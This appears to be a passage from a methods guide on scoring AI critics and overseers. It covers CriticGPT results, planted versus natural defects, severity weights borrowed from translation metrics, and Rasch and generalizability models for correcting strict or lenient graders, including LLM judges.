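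The researchers tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on naturally occurring ones that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 on six questions.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
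| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Misses some | Mentions all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Worst | Best |

The first two ratings resemble recall. The next two only loosely resemble precision, because a critique with one fake problem among ten claims can get the same rating as a critique with nine fake problems among ten.

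CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time on natural bugs. But it invented problems and nitpicked much more than people did.

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug, and models that invented more problems also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues used this to control the trade-off. They generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

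predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which missed fewer defects but included more false claims. The researchers said they did not know which balance would be best for training.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and seldom added any. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false claims and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. At a given rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT missed less than CriticGPT did alone.

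Having a known bug also made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, but agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description. This is the best argument for planting defects, since consistent grading makes differences between protocols easier to detect.

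CriticGPT also found defects that weren't on any list. The researchers ran it on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24 percent of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

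But catching more bugs didn't always lead to better verdicts. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard competitive-programming problem. They saw an AI critique of each solution but couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems this hard, but each solution got only one critique, from an early version of the critic without the search procedure. They suspect this imbalance explains the result.

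### Why long critiques gain recall cheaply

*FLAWS* limits models to ten excerpts per paper, ranked by importance, and limits the length of each excerpt. Without these limits, a model could find every error by highlighting the whole paper. The table shows how often each model's first excerpts included the planted error.

| Model | Median number of excerpts | First 1 | First 3 | First 6 | First 10 |
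|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 9 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4 to 5 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

GPT 5's recall is 3.5 points higher than Gemini's on the first three excerpts and 19.3 points higher on the first ten. Most of the difference comes from GPT 5 continuing to list candidate excerpts after Gemini has stopped. An experimenter who compares two protocols by recall should therefore use critiques of equal length, or report recall at several lengths as Xi and colleagues do.

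Newer systems have found a larger share of planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested several reviewing systems. The best was OpenAIReview, which reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6 percent of the errors, compared with 59.8 percent for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Combining OpenAIReview's results from six models brought the share to 83.3 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 39.1 percent in *FLAWS*, because the errors differ and Xi and colleagues discarded any that the inserting model could find.

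List length also affects recall. With the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, switching from a single prompt to OpenAIReview raised recall from 31.0 to 55.8 percent. On another set of papers, the same switch raised the number of comments per paper from 3.7 to about 13. Two commercial and open-source reviewers that list only five to ten priorities had low recall, but a busy author might still prefer them.

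In the hospital example, suppose A adds 12 stock complaints, such as "the sample may be too small" and "the testing may be unsound". If the experimenter accepts one of them as a match for the leak, A's recall rises to 1.00, while precision falls to 0.30 and F1 to 0.46. A benchmark that reported only recall would give A a perfect score. A strict rule that a complaint must identify the defect's cause would reject this match, since "the testing may be unsound" doesn't mention leaked records.

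The right balance depends on who reads the critique. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. They decided to put precision before recall, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a high value of

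P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, if a real finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 21 percent chance of being right. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance, because missed errors matter more and nobody has to read the false alarms. An experimenter can reflect this by setting β above 1 for training checks and below 1 for critiques that people will read.

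### Planted defects and natural ones

A critic can become good at finding inserted defects in particular. Without the added search procedure, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. An experimenter who tested it only on inserted bugs would have overestimated how much the training helped.

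Inserted bugs were also more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to catch. Natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers had collected only those a contractor had already caught. A list of natural defects leaves out any that every reviewer missed, and those matter most for scalable oversight.

Planted defects also have selection problems. Xi and colleagues kept only the errors that the inserting model failed to find, which makes the benchmark especially hard for that model. Nguyen and colleagues worry about the opposite, that errors written by a model may be easy for models to notice. They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and found 33 clearly valid, but this doesn't show that the planted errors resemble those that experts would worry about. The mix of errors also strongly affects detection rates, because their best system found 85 percent of errors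 in experimental design and analysis but only 47 percent of small changes to formulas and numbers.

A planted defect may also contradict the text around it. If someone edits the hospital program to leak test records but leaves the old accuracy in the report, an overseer could notice that the numbers don't match without understanding the leak. When an AI system makes this mistake itself, the program, the accuracy and the conclusion are consistent. So the experimenter should rerun the analysis after planting a defect and update the whole report. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, and small models struggled, which suggests that the inserted bugs had no obvious signs of tampering.

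It's best to test overseers on both kinds of defect and report the results separately. The hospital could also add defects found only after it had used a report, because these include some that every reviewer missed.

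## Weighting defects by severity

Overseer A missed the leak but still beat overseer B on recall and F1, because both measures count every defect equally. A hospital that relied on A's critique would fix five smaller problems and still trust the inflated accuracy figure.

Counting every error equally also hides differences between AI systems. A model that gets dates wrong can have the same error rate as one that invents court rulings. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated the severity of errors by 21 open-weight models on a scale from 0 to 4. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the two had similar error rates but clearly different distributions of severity.

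### Weighted recall and the crossing point

To take severity into account, experts label each defect on the reference list as minor, major or critical, and the experimenter gives each level a number of points, its severity weight. Then

weighted recall = points for the listed defects found / points for all listed defects

With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the hospital report's three minor defects, two major ones and one critical one are worth 3 + 10 + 25 = 38 points. A found all the minor and major defects, so its weighted recall is 13/38, or 0.34. B found the leak and one major defect, so its weighted recall is 30/38, or 0.79. If the experimenter leaves precision unweighted, A's F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.44 and B's rises from 0.44 to 0.72.

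The result depends on the weight of 25, which a reader may not accept. If a critical defect is worth c points and the other weights stay the same, A has 13 points and B has c + 5, so B leads whenever c is above 8. The general formula for this crossing point, where A is ahead on lesser defects and B on critical ones, is

c = (major weight × extra major defects A found + extra minor defects A found) / extra critical defects B found

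Here that is (5 × 1 + 3) / 1 = 8. The same formula works for two protocols if the experimenter adds up the defects found across all reports. If one protocol finds more defects at every level, there is no crossing point and the weights can't change the order.

Reporting the crossing point with every weighted score is useful because researchers use very different weights. Each set of unequal weights in this table comes from a study or guideline discussed below.

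| Weights (minor, major, critical) | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1, 5, 5 (no separate critical level) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1, 8, 24 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

All of these weights are linear, which assumes that defects add up and that enough minor ones equal a critical one. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, an overseer that finds 25 mislabeled axes gets as much credit as one that finds the leak.

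### How translation researchers chose their weights

Much of the research on severity weights comes from machine translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2014, annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a penalty. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give default weights of 0 for matters of preference, 1 for minor errors, 5 for major errors and 25 for critical errors. A major error seriously affects whether readers can understand or use the text. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. Lommel and colleagues argue that the weights should grow exponentially because the risk does, but this doesn't establish that 25 is the right number. Earlier MQM guidance recommended 1, 10 and 100.

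In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested different weights for major errors. Professional translators marked errors in ten translations of each text, including some by humans, from English to German and from Chinese to English. The researchers fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled the data to check how stable the ranking of the translation systems was under each weight. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

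They dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on what the translation is for, and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. They kept a 25-point penalty for passages too garbled to mark error by error. For the hospital report, without a critical level, the leak would count as one more major defect and A would be ahead again.

In their data the exact weights hardly mattered. Ranking the systems by major errors alone swapped only one pair of adjacent systems in each language direction. This may not hold for overseers, who may be good at finding different kinds of defect, as A and B are. A stable ranking may still be wrong, since stability only measures how much the ranking depends on the sample.

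*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested how the critical weight affects stability. Weights of 1, 5 and 10, the last for critical errors, scored 0.27, and raising the critical weight to 15 or 25 lowered the score to about 0.05. This is weak evidence for a critical weight of 10, because it is hard to see why going from 10 to 15 would remove most of the stability when going from 15 to 25 changes almost nothing.

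### Letting annotators set the overall score

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) replaces the MQM formula with a score chosen by the annotator. Annotators mark minor and major errors without recording their types, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. The MQM formula doubles the penalty when a text of the same quality is twice as long, and it may penalize one mistake several times if it affects several words.

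The annotators' own scores agreed with an independent set of professional MQM annotations better than formula scores did. The rank correlations were 0.227 against 0.170 in one run and 0.250 against 0.236 in another. Under the weights that best reproduced the annotators' own scores, a major error counted as much as 4.8 minor ones.

That is very close to the 5 that Freitag and colleagues chose by another method, but the training exercise may explain part of the agreement. Annotators were told in the exercise to give 80 to a sentence with one minor error, and 20 or 5 to a sentence with one major error. Those scores imply that a major error lowers the score 4 to 4.75 times as much as a minor one. Neither study had a general critical level, so neither supports a critical weight of 25.

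A later version of the method, described in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), keeps the two severity levels and the annotator's own score. It adds fuller descriptions of what each score range means and shows several translations side by side. Showing three at once instead of one cut the time per passage by 31 percent. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points.

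An experimenter could use the same approach to find weights for an oversight study. Experts would see which defects each critique found and rate the critique from 0 to 100 for how well it protects the hospital. The experimenter would then fit the weights that best reproduce those ratings, including a weight for critical defects. The experimenter would need to avoid suggesting a ratio in the training examples.

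### Gates

A gate sets the score to zero if the overseer misses any critical defect. Overseer A would get 0 and B would keep its 0.79. This assumes that no number of smaller findings makes up for a missed critical one, which seems reasonable for the hospital, since the report is unusable until someone fixes the leak. Translation buyers apply a similar rule to the translation itself. Lommel and colleagues note that in many systems a single critical error fails it.

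A heavy weight can act as a gate even if nobody intended one. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Union's Directorate-General for Translation, sets severity weights of 50, 150 and 1,500 and divides the penalty by the number of characters in the sample, counting any sample under 1,500 characters as 1,500. If the error type has a weight of 1, one critical error lowers a 1,500-character sample's score from 100 to 0, but a 3,000-character sample's score only to 50. *LQM* (2026), a translation metric, uses severity weights of 1, 5 and 25 and divides by the number of words. A single critical error lowers the score of a 25-word translation to 0 and that of a 100-word translation to 75.

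Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, used a gate to score the arguments of two AI debaters over what grade an essay deserved. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each debater from 1 to 3 on following instructions, on the quality of its justification and on its use of evidence. The total runs from 3 to 9, but the gate sets it to 0 if the judge flags a critical issue, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. Without this gate, a debater who followed instructions and argued fluently from a fabricated quotation could still get 7.

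However, one mistaken flag can outweigh everything else. Suppose an argument deserves 8 points and the judge wrongly flags such arguments one time in ten. The average score falls to 7.2, and false flags alone produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points, when the best and worst unflagged arguments are only 6 points apart. Breaking a rule of the debater's role can also trigger the flag, so a procedural lapse may lower the score as much as inventing evidence. Keramati and colleagues used a single judge model and say they can't tell from their results whether other judges would be consistent.

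Gates also discard information. An overseer who found the other five defects gets the same 0 as one who found nothing, and if most overseers miss the critical defects, the experiment can't distinguish between protocols. An overseer can pass a gate by listing every critical defect a report might have, so the experimenter still needs to report precision.

### Separate recall for each severity

An experimenter can avoid choosing weights by reporting recall separately for each severity level. A found 0 of 1 critical defects, 2 of 2 major ones and 3 of 3 minor ones, while B found 1 of 1, 1 of 2 and 0 of 3. Readers can then apply their own weights, but there is no single ranking. A researcher who didn't choose the main level in advance can also emphasize whichever one favors their preferred protocol.

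*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to compare AI and human peer reviews of 600 papers from three machine learning conferences. It pooled the flaws raised in any review of a paper, and a model checked each one against the paper and labeled it critical or minor. Critical flaws included methodological errors and flawed proofs, and minor ones included typos and formatting problems.

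| Reviewer | Recall, critical flaws | Recall, minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 |
| Human reviews | 0.311 | 0.253 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 |

Reviewer2, an AI system from 2024, found about twice as large a share of both critical and minor flaws as human reviews did, so it ranks above them whatever the weights. The ranking of TreeReview and human reviews does depend on the weights. If a paper has three minor flaws for each critical one, human reviews rank higher only when a critical flaw counts for more than about three minor ones. This threshold is approximate because the figures are averages over papers.

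Reviewer2's lead is probably real, since it held with three different judge models, but its size is less certain. Reviewer2's own findings make up much of the pool, which gives it an advantage. The human figure also describes individual reviews, while conference papers get several. Of the flaws people raised, 83.6 percent were each raised by only one reviewer, so a paper's human reviews together would contain considerably more.

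The model's severity labels are weaker still. Their chance-corrected agreement with the experts' labels was only 0.347. Phan and colleagues also report that all of the model's labels were within one level of the experts', but any labels would be, because there are only two levels.

High recall may not require specialized systems. On a subset of 60 papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a single prompt found 68.5% of critical flaws and 52.9% of minor ones.

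AI code reviewers also tend to do better on severe defects. *CR-Bench* (2026) found this for all four agents it tested. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), models on average found more than half of the major and critical defects but far fewer of the minor and trivial ones. After examining a sample of cases, the researchers concluded that severe defects leave clearer signs in code changes, reviewers' discussions and later revisions. The hospital's leak might leave none, because the program runs normally and reports an impressive accuracy. Recall on severe defects that someone has already discussed may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on defects like the leak.

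### Weights based on expected harm

If a defect's weight is supposed to reflect its consequences, the experimenter can try to estimate them directly:

weight = chance that missing the defect causes harm × cost of that harm

Suppose that missing the leak has a 40 percent chance of leading the hospital to spend $500,000 on a system that doesn't work, so the leak's weight is $200,000. Missing either major defect has a 20 percent chance of causing a $50,000 mistake, and each minor defect wastes $200 of staff time. A's critique then covers $20,600 of the $220,600 at stake, or 9 percent, and B's covers $210,000, or 95 percent. These estimates could be badly wrong without changing the order. For example, B stays ahead as long as missing the leak has more than about a 2 percent chance of leading the hospital to buy the system.

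This rule assumes that the harms are independent and that someone can estimate them. In practice, researchers often rely on judgment or convenience instead. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice on cancer treatment, gives its largest weight, 0.30, to approving unsupported therapies because of the risk to patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) weights mild, moderate and severe medical harms at 1, 8 and 24. Experts judged how severe each harm was, but the researchers chose the weights by searching for those that gave the most stable ranking, so the 24 does not mean that they estimated a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one.

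Weights can matter more for absolute scores than for rankings. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) measured what share of medical image questions an AI system could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. Switching from equal weights to 1, 2 and 4 or to 1, 3 and 9 barely changed which methods did best. But at an error limit of 20 percent, the steeper weights roughly halved the share on one dataset and raised it slightly on another. A hospital deciding whether an overseer is good enough to rely on should therefore check its results under several sets of weights, even if the same overseer ranks first under all of them.

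### Inflated and disputed severity labels

Overseers often label problems by severity. If the experimenter used those labels to set the weights, an overseer could raise its score by labeling every problem critical. The weights should instead come from the experts' labels on the reference list.

The overseer's severity labels still matter to whoever reads the critique, so the experimenter should score them separately. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of AI translation evaluators, reports the share of severe errors the evaluator found, whatever severity it gave them, and the share of its "severe" labels that match a truly severe error. Suppose A labels all eight of its claims critical, and B labels only the leak and a major defect critical. None of A's critical labels is right, and one of B's two is, the one for the leak.

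Counting severe labels alone won't reveal inflation. In the data of Freitag and colleagues, 12.1 percent of errors in English-to-German translations were major, but 46.7 percent were in Chinese-to-English translations. *In the Blind* (2026) analyzes a 2026 evaluation in which annotators called 49.1 percent of 561,481 errors major. These differences could come from the texts, the systems or the annotators' standards.

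The experts' labels may be unreliable too. Kocmi and colleagues compared two sets of MQM annotations of the same translations. About half of the errors in one set overlapped with an error in the other, but only 24 percent overlapped and had the same severity. So annotators who marked the same place agreed on its severity less than half the time. Random labels would have agreed more often, about 56 percent of the time, if about two-thirds were minor, as in each set.

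*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that both people and models agreed more on major errors than on minor ones.

Concrete definitions should help. For the hospital report, "critical" could mean that correcting the defect might reverse the main conclusion. Two experts can label each defect independently, without knowing which overseers found it. If they disagree, the experimenter should calculate the scores under both labels. For example, B leads by 0.79 to 0.34 if the leak is labeled critical, but trails by 0.56 to 0.72 if it is labeled major.

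### When a few critical defects decide the result

Heavy weights make a score depend on fewer defects. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many equally weighted items would give the same precision:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For the hospital report this is 38² / (25² + 2 × 5² + 3 × 1²) = 1,444 / 678, or about 2.1. If the overseer's results on the six defects are independent and equally uncertain, the six give only about as much information as two equally weighted defects. With a critical weight of 10 instead of 25, the figure is 3.5.

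Reporting recall separately by severity makes this problem visible but doesn't solve it. If 20 reports contain four critical defects and an overseer finds three, its critical recall is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 95 percent. If it finds 30 of 40, the interval narrows to between 60 and 86 percent.

PRISM shows signs of the same instability. When Phan and colleagues reran their original prompts, the ranking by minor recall changed for one of the 15 pairs of reviewers, and the ranking by critical recall changed for three.

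Planting defects is usually the only practical way to get 40 critical ones, although the results may not carry over to natural defects. An experimenter with only a handful of critical defects can recalculate the comparison leaving out each one in turn. If leaving out a single defect reverses the order of two protocols, the experimenter needs more reports to rank them.

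## Correcting for strict, lenient and inconsistent graders

Experts supply the reference grades, the rubric verdicts and the severity labels on defects, and some experts are stricter than others. If one expert would rate the hospital report 2 and another would rate it 3, an overseer who says 3 is counted right or wrong depending on which expert graded it. Students whose essays go to a lenient examiner similarly benefit from what the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) calls the "luck of the draw". Testing organizations call these differences rater effects and have spent decades working out how to measure and correct them.

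| Rater effect | What the grader does | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness or leniency | Grades everything too low or too high | A lower or higher average than other graders give the same outputs |
| Halo | Lets an overall impression decide the score on every criterion | Scores on separate criteria rise and fall together more than other graders' scores do |
| Central tendency | Avoids the top and bottom grades | Grades vary less than other graders' grades of the same outputs |
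| Drift | Becomes stricter or more lenient over time | Different grades for the same output in an early and a late session |
| Inconsistency | Applies no steady standard | Many grades that neither the output's quality nor the grader's strictness would predict |

*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), a guide for researchers in educational testing, covers all of these except drift. Educational researchers usually call strictness "severity", which is unrelated to the severity of a defect.

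### How the assignment of graders can create a false difference

Suppose two protocols lead to revised reports of equal quality, which a neutral grader would rate 3 on average. Two graders score the reports, one 0.4 points too leniently and the other 0.4 points too strictly. The lenient one grades 75 percent of protocol A's reports and 25 percent of protocol B's.

| | Lenient grader's average | Strict grader's average | Share graded by the lenient grader | Overall average |
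|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 3.4 | 2.6 | 75% | 3.2 |
| Protocol B | 3.4 | 2.6 | 25% | 2.8 |

Protocol A appears 0.4 points better, but the true difference is zero. Grading more reports in the same proportions would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Comparing the protocols separately for each grader gives the right answer, as long as the experimenter randomly chose which of a protocol's reports went to which grader.

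The problem also disappears if every grader scores every output. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative decisions by teams with and without AI, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because all four scored every submission, their differences in strictness canceled out when the researchers compared teams. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts those differences as disagreement, yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Very low agreement can come mostly from differences in strictness, which are much easier to correct than conflicting opinions.

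### The many-facet Rasch model

When each grader sees only some of the outputs, the usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician John Michael Linacre published in 1989. A facet is anything that regularly affects the grade, here the output, the grader and the criterion. The equation is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

- P_k / P_(k−1) is the odds that the grader gives grade k and not the grade just below it. The logarithm is the natural one.
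- θ is the quality of the output. Higher quality makes the higher grade more likely.
- ρ is the strictness of the grader.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Most reports may do well on layout and badly on statistical method, for example.
- τ_k is the step threshold, which is how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. Going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 2 to 3.

We fit the model, like the Bradley-Terry model, by finding the values that make the observed grades most probable. Suppose a report and a criterion both have a value of 0, and the four step thresholds are −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2. The table shows how likely each of three graders is to give each grade.

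| Grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (ρ = 1) | 16% | 44% | 33% | 6% | 0.3% | 2.3 |
| Neutral (ρ = 0) | 3% | 23% | 47% | 23% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Lenient (ρ = −1) | 0.3% | 6% | 33% | 44% | 16% | 3.7 |

The strict and lenient graders are 1.4 points apart on this report. On an excellent report with a quality of 4, they would be only about 0.3 points apart, because neither can give a grade above 5. Adding a fixed amount to every grade from a strict grader would not account for this change in the gap.

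Once the model has estimated a report's quality, the experimenter can calculate the average grade a neutral grader would give it. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, calls this the fair score. On TestDaF, a German language test for people who want to study in Germany, two of 29 trained raters marked each of about 1,360 essays. The gap between the strictest and most lenient raters was about a third as wide as the gap between the best and worst candidates. Two candidates both averaged 4.50, but their fair scores were 4.85 and 4.03. Two very lenient raters had marked the second candidate's essay. Using fair scores would have changed the final level of 13.5 percent of candidates.

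*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 people rated news summaries. Before the correction, T5 had the highest average rating of the AI systems. After it, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its ratings from an unusually strict rater.

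This is a good reason to check for strictness but weak evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model to each system's ratings because they couldn't estimate a joint model, so the corrected scores may not be on the same scale. They call the study a proof of concept.

Experimenters can correct severity labels on defects in the same way. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking AI answers to veterinary questions, uses a Rasch model to separate how harmful a claim could be from how sensitive each annotator is to harm.

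### Why graders must share some outputs

Suppose the lenient grader had graded only protocol A's reports and the strict grader only protocol B's. The averages would be 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B. That 0.8-point gap could come entirely from the graders or entirely from the protocols. No statistical model can separate these explanations unless both graders have graded some of the same outputs or there is some other link between them.

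An experimenter who looked only at the standard errors and fit statistics would miss this mistake. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for a widely used Rasch program, unlinked groups of graders make the results ambiguous but don't affect those numbers. Groups can also become unlinked during the work, for example if graders are supposed to change partners and don't. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* therefore advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive.

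The links between graders can be quite sparse. Linacre's *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes a plan in which each essay gets one rating and no judge rates the same candidate twice, so candidates who wrote several essays link the judges. The plan needs 96 ratings, 8 percent of the number needed if every judge rated every essay, but its estimates are imprecise. An oversight experiment could link graders through overseers who each wrote several critiques, though this assumes that an overseer's critiques are about equally good.

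A linking set, a small group of outputs that everyone grades, avoids that assumption. For a spoken English test, *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* had all raters score six benchmark recordings in addition to their normal work. Even smaller sets were enough to put all raters and candidates on one scale.

Even when all the graders are on one scale, the correction can be inaccurate if they share too few outputs. Suppose six graders differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.32 points, and the remaining noise in a single grade has a variance of 0.4. With six shared outputs, the standard error of each grader's estimated strictness is about 0.24 points, or three quarters of the standard deviation in strictness itself. With 12 shared outputs, it falls to 0.17.

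### How to read misfit

The fitted model gives an expected grade for every output and grader. Misfit statistics measure how far the actual grades fall from these expectations. The simpler one, outfit, is the average over a grader's grades of

(actual grade − expected grade)² / expected variance of the grade

A grader who varies as much as the model predicts has an outfit of about 1. In the table above, the neutral grader's expected grade is 3.0 with a variance of 0.72, so a 5 from that grader would contribute 4 / 0.72, or 5.6, to the average. A few such grades can raise outfit considerably. A related statistic, infit, is more sensitive to many moderately unexpected grades.

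Eckes cites a common rule that accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and a stricter rule of 0.7 to 1.3. A value well above the range means the grader is erratic. Correcting for strictness won't help much, because it shifts the grader's average but leaves the noise.

A grader with a value below the range may be giving almost everything a 3 (central tendency) or giving every criterion the same score (halo), though the value may look like a sign of careful work. About a quarter of the TestDaF essay raters fell below 0.7, and none exceeded 1.3. The experimenter can tell the two problems apart by checking how often the grader uses each grade and how closely the scores on different criteria match.

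### What the model cannot repair

The Rasch model measures each grader's strictness relative to the other graders, so it can't detect a bias that all of them share. If every expert overlooks the leak and rates the original hospital report 4, their grades agree, the misfit statistics look normal, and the estimated quality is far too high. To detect this error, the experimenter needs information from outside the grades, such as defects planted in some of the reports.

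The basic model also assigns each grader a single level of strictness. In the TestDaF essays, more than a third of the combinations of rater and criterion departed significantly from the model's predictions, compared with under 4 percent of the combinations of rater and candidate. Raters were fairly even-handed between candidates but differed in which criteria they marked harshly. An experimenter can add a term for each such combination, but this requires more grades. The most important term to test in an oversight study is grader by protocol, because a grader who dislikes long critiques will penalize whichever protocol produces them.

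The basic model also doesn't allow for drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the model assumes strictness doesn't depend on the order in which outputs are rated, although a rating may depend on the outputs the rater has just seen.

### How many graders are enough

Generalizability theory helps determine how many graders an experiment needs by splitting the variation in grades into parts and predicting how reliable an average would be with more graders. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, distinguishes reliability for absolute decisions from reliability for rankings. An absolute decision, such as whether a report is good enough to use, depends on the grade itself, so differences in strictness count as error. Those differences cancel out when ranking outputs that all have the same graders.

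Suppose the variance is 0.5 for real differences between outputs, 0.1 for differences in graders' strictness, and 0.4 for the residual, which includes random noise and graders' particular opinions of particular outputs. With n graders,

reliability for absolute decisions = 0.5 / (0.5 + (0.1 + 0.4) / n)

reliability for rankings = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 / n)

| Graders per output | Absolute decisions | Rankings |
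|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The ranking column applies only if the same people grade every output. If different outputs go to different graders and nobody corrects for strictness, the lower figures apply to rankings too. All the figures depend on how much the outputs vary. If their variance were 0.1 instead of 0.5, three equally good graders would reach only 0.38 for absolute decisions.

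An experimenter who wants to rank overseers may spend money better by having each one review more reports than by having more experts grade each review. Brennan gives invented variances for a similar case, a writing test in which each person answers several essay questions. With 12 gradings per person, those variances imply a reliability of 0.78 for ranking people if three questions have four raters each, and 0.82 if six questions have two raters each.

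### Automated graders have rater effects too

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends treating an automated grader as another rater and demonstrating its agreement, strictness and fairness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this in a pre-registered audit of 12 models from four companies. Each model graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

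On average, the most lenient model graded 30 points above the human grades and the strictest 189 points below them. Yet the models' correlations with the human grades all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores strictness, so an experimenter who chose an automated grader by correlation alone could get one anywhere in that 219-point range. On four sets of English essays, the models' averages were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent.

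Differences in strictness between models made up 16.7 percent of the variance in grades. Putting Sunkavalli's variances into the formula for absolute decisions gives a reliability of 0.60 for one run of one model, 0.63 for the average of three runs of one model, and 0.82 for the average of three different models. Averaging runs of the same model helps less because it reduces random variation but not the effect of that model's strictness.

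Even a panel of models can share a bias. The 12 models averaged 88 points below the human grades, a gap that a Rasch model fitted to the AI grades alone could not detect. The human grades came from essay-correction websites with unknown graders, so the 88 points may partly reflect those websites' leniency, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human grades.

Updates also changed the models' strictness. All five comparisons of an older model with a newer one from the same company showed a statistically significant shift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If an experimenter graded protocol A before an update like these and protocol B afterward, the update could easily affect the scores more than the difference between the protocols did.

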